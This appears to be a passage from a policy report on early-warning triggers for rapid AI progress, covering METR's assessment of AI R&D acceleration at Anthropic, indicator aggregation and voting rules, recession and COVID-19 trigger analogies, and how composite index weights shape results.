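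The automation figure is also the easiest to turn into an early warning. By extrapolating Anthropic's internal data, Todd estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic says it expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate on slowing down, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. In December, when OpenAI proposed a single shared limit, Anthropic replied that it still favoured several measures.

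### METR's judgement of Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest example so far of experts judging mixed evidence about AI progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over 11 weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

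The team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds separate metrics for pretraining and reinforcement learning, analyses of how much AI speeds up the staff, and forecasts for a future model. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to its unreleased models.

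The evidence that METR could publish centres on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, which it builds largely on internal benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

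A funder with only the index would have to choose between 1.4 and 1.9. METR could compare both figures with the other evidence it had seen, and most of the staff involved settled on a factor of about two, with wide uncertainty, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The AI Futures Project then used that factor in its November forecast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said that the link to wider real-world ability was uncertain.

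METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not causing the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

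The 80 percent figure was soon disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. This is separate from the compute for training, which METR had ruled out. The argument uses a model that Greenblatt developed:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

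Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the company doubles its compute for experiments to match. Progress then doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it only to 2^0.55, or 1.46, times its old rate. By this measure AI is directly responsible for 46 percent of the increase, and Tadepalli likewise puts its share below half. The dispute is partly about definitions, since AI led the company to buy the compute by making it more useful. It still matters for strategy, because Tadepalli's account strengthens the case for regulating the compute that developers use for experiments.

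### Readers who find what they expect

People using a dashboard without a rule can give the most weight to whichever indicator supports what they already think. Someone who expected fast progress could read Newman's list in 2026 and point to mathematics, while a sceptic could point to GDP. A sceptic could also cite METR's estimate of a factor of two, because Newman's slow scenario has AI speeding up the work of human researchers "by only a factor of two". The two figures measure different things, but a dashboard doesn't stop people from treating them as the same.

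People with much of the same evidence reached different conclusions about Anthropic. In August, the company said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

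The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. Deciding whether a threshold worded like that has been crossed takes nearly as much judgment as interpreting a dashboard.

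There is also some evidence that experts don't simply see what they expect. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If they had simply seen what they expected, the team would have reported something close to its expectations. Mowshowitz, who had expected fast progress, changed his views only slightly. People whose expectations the report contradicted changed their views more, as they should. But METR's staff had spent 11 weeks on one question and had to defend their answer in public, while a funder who glances at a dashboard once a month has to do neither.

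### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", giving as its reason that the information could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing parts include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

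An outsider can therefore check the published analysis of the AECI, which is consistent with any value from 1.1 to 2.9, but can't check why METR settled on about 2. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed two facts that affect how far to trust that judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. And METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

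A developer can also decide which indicators outsiders get to verify. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The 6 percent figure that Anthropic published in September therefore still has not been independently verified.

Access lets outsiders catch mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR found that the sample was small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on later evidence, including its own tests. Someone who read only Anthropic's report could easily have accepted the right conclusion because of a flawed survey.

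Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, stress how unusual the assessment was, since most public information about AI's risks comes from the companies themselves. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might give legislators the full evidence, but funders and other governments would still have to rely on someone else's account of it.

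### A dashboard that starts a review

Two-stage designs are meant to keep the breadth of a dashboard without leaving the final decision vague. In the first stage, the dashboard can only start a review. In the second, whether to act depends on a clear condition or the decision of a named panel.

The cost rule shows why splitting the decision helps. A needless pivot may do substantial harm, but a needless review takes only a few weeks of some people's time. Suppose a needless review does 0.1 units of harm, while failing to review when a pivot is needed does 9. The threshold for a review is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 9), or about 1 percent, even if the threshold for the pivot is 10 percent. Many false alarms are acceptable at the review stage, so it can use early and noisy indicators that would be poor triggers on their own.

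The World Health Organization already works this way. Under its International Health Regulations, a country asks four questions about an unusual outbreak and must notify the WHO if the answer to any two is yes. The director-general consults an emergency committee before deciding whether to declare an international emergency. The temporary recommendations that follow expire after three months unless the WHO extends them. A panel can still be slow. The committee was split over COVID-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general did not declare an emergency until 30 January.

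For AI, the think tank IFP proposes a version in which the decision depends on a clear condition. Thresholds would be set after careful analysis of which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources to other work, such as using its compute and staff to develop applications of existing models. A clear condition suits a government, which has to tell companies in advance what will happen to them, but a funder can use a panel instead.

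### One design in detail

Suppose funders A, B and C adopt the following plan.

One named analyst updates five indicators every month: the ECI's slope ratio, METR's time horizon, the share of AI research that AI leads at any developer, the latest independent estimate of AI R&D acceleration, and a forecast of when AI will outperform top experts. Each has a written threshold, such as 25 percent for the share of research that AI leads. A review starts the day any indicator passes its threshold. Requiring, say, three of the five to pass would start fewer reviews, but there is little need for that when reviews take little effort.

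The funders name a panel of five people in advance, none of whom works for an AI developer or depends on the funders' grants. Two are forecasters with good records, one is an evaluator who has seen a developer's private data, one is known for expecting fast progress and one for expecting slow progress. They have 30 days to estimate how likely it is that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks within three years. Each member writes down a probability and the reasons for it before the panel talks, then gives a second probability after the discussion. The funders publish both sets of answers.

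If the median of the final answers is 10 percent or more, each funder moves 30 percent of its uncommitted money to urgent work within 14 days. The panel may extend its deadline once, by 30 days, if it names a specific piece of evidence due in that time. If it still gives no answer, half of the money moves anyway, so nobody can block the pivot by stalling.

After an alarm, the panel votes again every quarter. The alarm ends if the median is below 5 percent in two consecutive votes, and it lapses after a year unless the panel renews it. When the alarm ends, the funders still honour any grants they have already made.

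In 2026, Anthropic's figure of 26 percent would have started a review on 17 September. METR would not have finished its assessment by the panel's first deadline, 17 October. With an extension to 16 November, the panel could have read that assessment, published on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project's revised forecast of 10 November. The money would have moved by the end of November, 74 days after the review began. Time horizons grow by about 60 percent in that time at their current pace, but a funder could accept that delay.

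The plan would also have worked if the panel's members disagreed considerably. Ege Erdil's estimate of 20 percent and the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent are for similar events within the three years, so a panel with that range of views would have voted to act. The members would not have had to agree on whether AI caused 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration or less than half. The choice of members would matter much more if their estimates fell on both sides of 10 percent, since replacing one person could then change the result.

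A panel doesn't solve the problem of private evidence. Its evaluator might have evidence that the other four can't see, and they would have to decide how far to trust a colleague who can't explain an answer. Funders could reduce this difficulty by asking evaluators to also negotiate, before they start work, the right to state publicly whether each threshold on an agreed list has been crossed, answering yes, no or can't tell. METR was already free to share its highest-level conclusions, so this would be a small extension of its terms. A yes would reveal very little to a competitor, and the funders could act on it without seeing the data.

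## Whether more signals mean fewer errors

People who combine many signals, whether in an index, a forecast aggregate or a dashboard, expect the separate errors to cancel out. How much they cancel out depends mostly on whether the signals tend to go wrong together.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose n indicators each show the true pace of AI progress plus some error. The errors have a standard deviation of σ, which is their typical size, and the correlation between the errors of any two indicators is ρ. At ρ = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they are identical. The variance of the error in the average is then

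σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The square root of this variance is the standard error, or the typical error of the average. Adding indicators shrinks the second term in the brackets, because errors that affect only one indicator tend to cancel out. It does nothing to the first term, because any error that all the indicators share is still there after averaging. With σ = 1, the formula gives these standard errors:

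| Number of indicators | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

If the indicators' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging more indicators can't bring the standard error below 0.71 times that of a single indicator. Two indicators with unrelated errors are enough to reach that level. A funder that follows nine coding and mathematics benchmarks would therefore gain almost nothing from a tenth, and would gain more from a measure with different weaknesses. Company revenue is one such measure, because training on similar tasks can inflate a benchmark score but not revenue.

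An extra signal can make an average worse. If a good indicator has a typical error of 1 and a poor one has a typical error of 3, their simple average has a typical error of 1.58, even if the errors are unrelated. The best weights in that case, 90 percent for the good indicator and 10 percent for the poor one, reduce the error only to 0.95. If the correlation between the errors is above one third, the funder does best to ignore the poor indicator (or, in theory, to give it a negative weight).

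The formula also assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If every indicator overstates progress by 20 percent, so does their average.

### Voting rules for five indicators

Many triggers count how many indicators signal a pivot instead of averaging their values. Suppose a funder has five independent indicators. Each gives a false alarm in 10 percent of cases where a pivot isn't warranted and detects 80 percent of cases where it is. The last column below gives each rule's expected harm, assuming a 10 percent chance that a pivot is warranted, 1 unit of harm from a false alarm and 9 from a miss.

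| Rule for pivoting | False alarms | Detections | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator used alone | 10% | 80% | 0.27 |
| Any one of five | 41% | Nearly 100% | 0.37 |
| Two of five | 8% | 99% | 0.08 |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% | 0.06 |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 74% | 0.24 |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% | 0.61 |

The "any one" and "all five" rules do more harm than relying on a single indicator, because each reduces one kind of error but makes the other much more common. The middle rules reduce both kinds. "Three of five" does the least harm if misses and false alarms are as bad as assumed here, but "two of five" would be better if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. "Any one" can still be a sensible rule for starting a review, as in the plan for funders A, B and C.

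These rates are for a single check. A funder that checks every quarter for three years makes 12 checks. If errors are independent from quarter to quarter, a single indicator has a 72 percent chance of giving at least one false alarm in that period, compared with 10 percent for the "three of five" rule.

Correlation between the indicators removes much of the benefit of combining them. Suppose the five indicators are independent half of the time, and the other half they all give the same reading because they share a source of error. The correlation between any two of them is then 0.5. False alarms under the "three of five" rule rise from 0.9 to 5.4 percent, and detections fall from 94 to 87 percent. The rule still causes less harm than using one of the five indicators alone (0.16 units compared with 0.27), but a single better indicator, with 5 percent false alarms and 90 percent detections,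 would cause only 0.14 units.

Correlation has a larger effect when all five indicators must agree. If the indicators are independent, unanimous agreement raises the probability that a pivot is warranted from 10 percent to more than 99.9 percent. If their correlation is 0.5, it raises the probability to only 56 percent, because unanimous false alarms are 5,000 times as common as with independent indicators.

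### Waiting for agreement

Voting also takes time, because indicators respond to the same change at different speeds. Suppose AI progress speeds up, and five indicators show it after 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16 months. If the danger arrives after 18 months, "any one" gives the funder 16 months of lead time, "three of five" gives 11, and "all five" gives 2, which might be enough for a developer but not for a funder.

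Indicators that share errors tend to agree sooner, so quick agreement can be a sign of weak evidence. A funder who waits for several indicators loses lead time, but can recover some of it by making partial commitments, such as recruiting staff when the second indicator fires and making grants when the third does.

### The acceleration of 2024

AI researchers have had one good chance to see whether their indicators agree. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the highest ECI scores between December 2021 and December 2025. Two joined straight lines fitted the scores best when they met on 8 April 2024. The highest scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90 percent acceleration. A similar analysis of METR's time horizon found a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024.

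The estimates are rough, because only 17 models set a new record on the index in those four years. The 90 percent intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines scored better than one in 80 to 90 percent of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the added complexity.

Suppose a funder had set its trigger for changing strategy at a slope ratio of 1.5. Both the ECI and the time horizon showed progress speeding up, but only the ECI would have set off the trigger. The analysis also used data that ended 20 months after the acceleration it identified, so a funder that waited for such an analysis would have kept its old strategy for nearly two years after progress sped up.

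Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the finding on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning problems.

For each metric, Epoch AI compared eight curves. One was a straight line, which means steady progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five get steeper over time, from a curve that accelerates very gradually to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

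A flexible curve can fit past data closely by following the noise, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to at least the first four or five results and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then repeated the process, adding one result each time. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four different ways, for instance by counting only the main releases of three developers, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

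The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these three metrics, two separate lines made the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line predicted WeirdML best.

Several of the steepening curves fit individual metrics nearly as well, so the study could not establish the exact shape of the growth. That shape greatly affects lead time. If reasoning models brought a single change of pace, a funder can plan the next three years by extending the new line, but that plan will be too slow if progress is still accelerating.

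### Whether the three metrics are independent

One reading is that three different instruments detected the same acceleration. An error in METR's human completion times, for example, could not have produced the bend in the ECI, which doesn't use them. The acceleration also has a plausible cause, because reasoning models arrived and developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning at about the same time.

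The objection is that the three metrics overlap. For example, FrontierMath results count toward both the ECI and the mathematics index. Epoch AI cautions that all three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The metrics could therefore agree about progress in these fields and still be wrong about AI progress in general.

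These indicators may also share a measurement artefact. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the old ones did, steady progress would look faster once models reached them. The ECI estimates a slope for each benchmark to correct for this, but the correction works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. METR's task suite could have a similar problem because it combines very short software tasks with longer projects. WeirdML is a single test that doesn't combine different sets of tasks in this way, and it showed no acceleration, as we would expect if the acceleration elsewhere were an artefact.

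Epoch AI offers two other explanations for the WeirdML result. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a bend in the trend. If the first explanation is right, the result still matters to anyone worried about automated AI research, because WeirdML is the only one of the four metrics devoted to machine learning.

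Measurement problems can also hide an acceleration. In the figures Epoch AI used, the longest time horizon rose from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, and to nearly five hours by November 2025. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. If so, the earlier rise took little improvement and the later one took a lot, so the true acceleration was larger than 40 percent.

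There is good evidence that progress in programming and mathematics sped up, but much weaker evidence that AI progress sped up across the board. A rough calculation shows how much the strength of the combined evidence depends on whether the metrics are independent. Suppose a funder starts with a 20 percent probability that progress has accelerated generally, and each metric has an 80 percent chance of showing an acceleration if there was one and a 10 percent chance if there wasn't. If the metrics are independent, and three show an acceleration while WeirdML doesn't, the probability rises to 97 percent. If the three share all their errors, they count as one, WeirdML cancels most of their effect, and the probability rises only to 31 percent.

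Another mathematics benchmark would do little to settle the matter. Epoch AI would like to add tests from other fields, but few benchmarks cover models from the weak ones of 2023 to the latest.

### Two recession warnings that were wrong

Economists have used both single and combined triggers to warn of recessions. The Sahm rule fires when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. The economist Claudia Sahm created it in 2019 as a trigger for government stimulus payments, because the official announcement of a recession can come after the recession has ended.

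The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) reports that the rule gave a signal within the first four months of all nine US recessions since 1960. It also gave a signal too early before two of them, and in November 1976 it gave one when there was no recession. Sahm chose the rule when most of this history was already known. Only later events test it fairly, and it correctly signaled the 2020 recession.

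On 2 August 2024, the government reported an unemployment rate of 4.3 percent for July. That put the three-month average 0.53 points above its low, which triggered the rule. Sahm did not believe a recession had begun. *Wall Street is worrying about the 'Sahm Rule,' which predicts recessions* (Hetzner, 2024) had reported a few days earlier that she was not yet worried, and *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) quoted her on the day as saying "this time really could be different". Unemployment can rise because companies dismiss people or because more people start looking for work, and only the first is a typical sign of recession. According to the Congressional Research Service, newcomers and people returning to the labour force accounted for about a third of the past year's increase.

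The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes the Leading Economic Index, which combines ten indicators, including factory hours, building permits, share prices and consumer expectations. The index anticipates turning points in the economy by about seven months, according to the group's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index*. The group guards against false alarms by requiring both that most of the components are weakening and that the index has fallen by more than a set amount over six months.

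The Conference Board's *LEI signals US on cusp of recession* (August 2022) warned that the rule was at or near a recession signal. In January 2024, The Conference Board still expected the economy to shrink in the second and third quarters of that year. It withdrew the signal on 20 February 2024. The index was still falling, but six of its ten components had improved over the previous six months, so the first condition no longer held. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the second quarter.

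| | Sahm rule | Leading Economic Index |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Unemployment rate | Ten indicators |
| Usual timing | First months of a recession | About seven months before a turning point |
| Recent warning | August 2024 | August 2022 to January 2024 |
| Recession followed? | No | No |

Ten indicators together therefore did no better than one. The combined index was wrong for about 18 months, even though its rule required a decline to be both deep and widespread. Three of its components track manufacturers' orders or working hours and a fourth is a survey of new orders, so they depend on the same parts of the economy. The Conference Board also changed the required fall from 4.0 percent in 2022 to 4.4 percent in 2024, so the trigger was less fixed than it seemed.

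Requiring both triggers would have prevented the first false alarm. Unemployment fell to 3.4 percent in April 2023, so the Sahm rule did not trigger alongside the index. But waiting for the Sahm rule means giving up the seven months of notice that the index is supposed to provide. The think tank Employ America points out that people usually design such rules to avoid false alarms, which makes them much more useful for responding to a recession than for preventing one.

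Later data made the Sahm rule's alarm look less mistaken. In 2024, job counts looked healthier than the unemployment rate, but Sahm (2026), in *A Year With No Jobs*, explains that this gap came largely from delays in measuring employment. The government's preliminary revision removed 911,000 jobs from the count for March 2025, and the weakness had begun in the summer of 2024. There was still no recession, but companies had almost stopped adding jobs.

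So a vote among labour-market indicators in August 2024 could have overruled the more accurate one because of figures that turned out to be wrong. The Sahm rule's alarm was false for someone preparing for a recession, but largely right for someone who wanted to help people looking for their first job. Because an alarm's accuracy depends on its purpose, an AI safety funder could be misled by a trigger for "AGI" if its real concern is automated research.

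### Hospital admissions in Austin

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the city of Austin, Texas, tied its restrictions to one number, the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions in the area. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021), Yang, Sürer and colleagues describe how they chose the thresholds. Confirmed cases depended on how many people got tested, and deaths came weeks too late, so admissions gave the clearest early sign that hospitals would soon fill up.

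The city wanted to keep enough intensive-care beds while spending as little time as possible under strict rules. Yang and colleagues simulated the epidemic many times with a model fitted to local hospital data. They then searched for thresholds that would keep patients within the 331 available beds in at least 95 percent of the simulations at the lowest social and economic cost. Their answer was to tighten restrictions when average daily admissions passed 10, 20 and 120. They compared this plan with two others over a simulated year:

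| Trigger | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds | Median days in the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions, Austin's thresholds | 2.7% | 14 |
| Share of intensive-care beds in use, based on French thresholds | 38% | 39 |
| New cases, based on thresholds from the Harvard Global Health Institute | 0% | 42 |

The trigger based on bed use led to more days of strict rules than Austin's and still failed far more often, because patients fill intensive-care beds only after they are admitted to hospital. The trigger based on cases was safe but kept the city closed three times as long. The comparison is biased towards Austin's plan, because Yang and colleagues tuned its thresholds to the local epidemic but didn't tune those of the other two. All three plans in the table also rely on one indicator, so the results are better evidence about how to choose an indicator and threshold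 than about how many indicators to use.

In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200, because other patients needed beds and staff were short. Yang and colleagues recalculated and found that the two strictest stages should start earlier. City leaders feared losing public trust, so they waited until admissions began to rise before announcing the change. Austin entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021.

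By March 2021, Austin's county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. The trigger may explain some of the difference, but cities also differ in wealth, age and willingness to follow rules, so we can't tell how much from the death rates. The narrow margin in January is better evidence that the trigger fired in time. With so narrow a margin, much depended on checking the assumptions behind the trigger, because it would have fired later at the original threshold of 120.

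### A combined measure that matched one of its parts

In February 2022, the US public health agency CDC introduced a combined measure called COVID-19 Community Levels. It rated every county low, medium or high on hospital admissions and on the share of hospital beds that COVID-19 patients occupied. Which of two scales applied to these ratings depended on whether the county had at least 200 new cases per 100,000 people in the past week. The county's overall level was the higher of the two ratings. Taking the higher rating is an "any one" rule, which favours false alarms over misses.

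A year later, *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues, 2023) compared these ratings with ones based on admissions alone. The two agreed over 99 percent of the time across 3,220 counties and more than a year of weekly ratings. When they differed, the combined rating was higher. CDC replaced the combined measure with admissions in May 2023, when it was about to lose some of its other data.

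Scobie and colleagues were not surprised by the agreement, because admissions had been the main influence on the combined rating and both systems used the same thresholds. The extra signals almost never changed the rating. Most of the disagreements came during heavy outbreaks in February and March 2022, when a warning could have mattered most, so the other signals may have been slightly more useful than the 1 percent suggests.

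An indicator that agrees with hospital admissions may also fail to predict the outcome that matters. *Generating simple classification rules to predict local surges in COVID-19 hospitalizations* (2023) criticises the Community Levels because CDC had not explicitly tied them to that outcome, which was whether hospitals would run out of room. The study looks for simple rules that predict this four or eight weeks ahead. Austin had set its threshold by working back from the same outcome.

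CDC kept several other indicators for a separate purpose. Emergency visits for COVID-19 and the share of tests that came back positive both rose about four days before admissions did, so they could serve as early warnings. But their relationship to admissions could change. From April 2022, the same rate of admissions corresponded to a share of positive tests almost three times as high as before in one data source, partly because fewer people were getting tested. A formula with fixed weights would have given a higher reading, as if the epidemic had worsened.

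### What the comparison can't supply for AI

The false-alarm and detection rates in the voting table are only examples. They can't be measured from past data on AI, because nobody has seen AI outperform top experts at virtually all tasks. By contrast, economists can check a recession rule against nine recessions, Scobie and colleagues could compare about 180,000 weekly county ratings, and Yang and colleagues could simulate hundreds of epidemics with a model based on real patients.

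The correlation between two indicators' errors is just as hard to measure, because doing so requires knowing when each indicator was wrong. ECI scores and time horizons rise together, but they would do so whether both were good guides to danger or both were bad guides for the same reason.

Austin's indicator was also much closer to the harm it was meant to prevent. Between 30 and 45 percent of the city's hospital patients with COVID-19 needed intensive care in 2020, so planners could use admissions to forecast how many intensive care beds they would need. No comparable figure exists for the ECI. A developer might also manipulate a score, whereas patients don't try to manipulate admissions.

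Smaller events that have happened more than once offer a partial substitute. A funder could list ten past surprises, such as the first model to work alone for hours or the first to break into a well-defended network, and check which indicators had moved six months before each one. It would need to write the list before looking at the indicators, to avoid picking surprises that its preferred indicator had predicted. The results would give rough error rates for modest advances, but these might not apply to much larger ones.

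A funder can also test whether its decision depends on the unknown correlation. In the example based on Epoch AI's four metrics, the probability of a general acceleration was 31 or 97 percent, depending on that correlation. If the funder would change strategy at 10 percent, it should do so in either case. If its threshold is 50 percent, it should first look for a signal that doesn't depend on mathematics or code.

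## Whether the choice of components and weights decides the result

To merge several indicators into one number, someone has to decide which indicators to include, how much each one counts and how to combine them. Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 on coding, 90 on mathematics and 10 on long-term memory, and a funder plans to change strategy when the combined score passes 60. The funder will change strategy if it uses the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average), which is 63, but not if it uses the geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together), which is 43.

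### When a strength should offset a weakness

Both means belong to one family of formulas. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the *power mean* is

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one:

| Rule | Exponent p | Result for 90, 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Very large | 90 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 63 |
| Geometric mean | Approaching 0 | 43 |
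| Harmonic mean | −1 | 25 |
| Lowest score | Very negative | 10 |

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD published with the European Commission's research centre, uses the term *compensability* for how far a high score on one measure can offset low scores on others. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is 2.1. The United Nations changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, so that high income could no longer fully offset poor health.

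The handbook also warns that the weights in an ordinary average set how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, though people often mistake them for measures of importance. If coding has a weight of 20 percent and memory 10 percent, a one-point gain in coding cancels a two-point loss in memory. Someone who thinks coding is twice as important as memory may not agree that gains in one can offset losses in the other at that rate.

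For AI, the right rule for combining scores depends on how the abilities would be used. Suppose a cyberattack has three steps that must all succeed, and a model's chances on them are 90, 90 and 10 percent. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time, so even the geometric mean, about 43 percent, makes the model look too dangerous. But if a skilled criminal does the third step, the chance rises to as much as 81 percent, and the model's weakness hardly matters. A funder worried about AI acting alone should therefore choose a rule that penalizes weaknesses heavily, while one worried about misuse by experts should not.

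A developer can also easily keep the geometric mean low by letting one score fall. If the memory score falls from 10 to 1, the geometric mean drops from 43 to 20, although the model is as good as ever at coding and mathematics. It would be safer to list the separate routes to serious harm, score each route by the weakest ability it requires, and act on the highest of those scores. If one route needs only coding and mathematics, its score is 90 however bad the model's memory is. People would still have to agree on the routes, and they could miss one.

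### Stated weights and actual influence

Even people who agree on the weights may not get the index they intended. In *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013), Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli measured how much each component really influences an index y. Their measure for a component x is

Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

A component's influence on an index can be measured as the share of the variation in the index that someone could predict from that component alone. Suppose two unrelated tests each have a weight of 50 percent, and their scores have standard deviations of 20 and 5 points. The first test then accounts for 94 percent of the variation in the index and the second for 6 percent. They would have equal influence if the first had a weight of 20 percent and the second 80 percent.

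Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings. A component's stated weight was often very different from its actual influence on the index. Sometimes the components were correlated in such a way that no set of positive weights could give them their intended influence.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that simple weights often do well, so an index may not need carefully estimated ones. In one example, the aim was to predict how professors would later rate graduate students. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings. Predictions using weights estimated from past students had a correlation of 0.38 when tested on new students, and predictions using equal weights on standardised scores had a correlation of 0.48.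 Estimated weights can do worse because they also fit chance patterns in a small sample.

This helps anyone who must combine indicators without much data. But Dawes assumed that someone had already picked relevant variables and knew whether higher or lower values were better for each. He could also check the predictions against real ratings, which nobody can yet do for an index of AI progress.

### Ten domains, one AGI score

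Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used equal weights in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Drawing on a theory of human intelligence, they divide cognition into ten domains and give each domain up to 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
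|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

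Here too, equally weighted components had unequal influence. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing together have 30 percent of the weight and accounted for 19 of the 30 points gained, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed also have 30 percent and accounted for none.

In the total, GPT-5's perfect score in mathematics also offsets its score of zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 in total and still have a kind of amnesia that would severely limit it, so they publish the ten component scores alongside the total.

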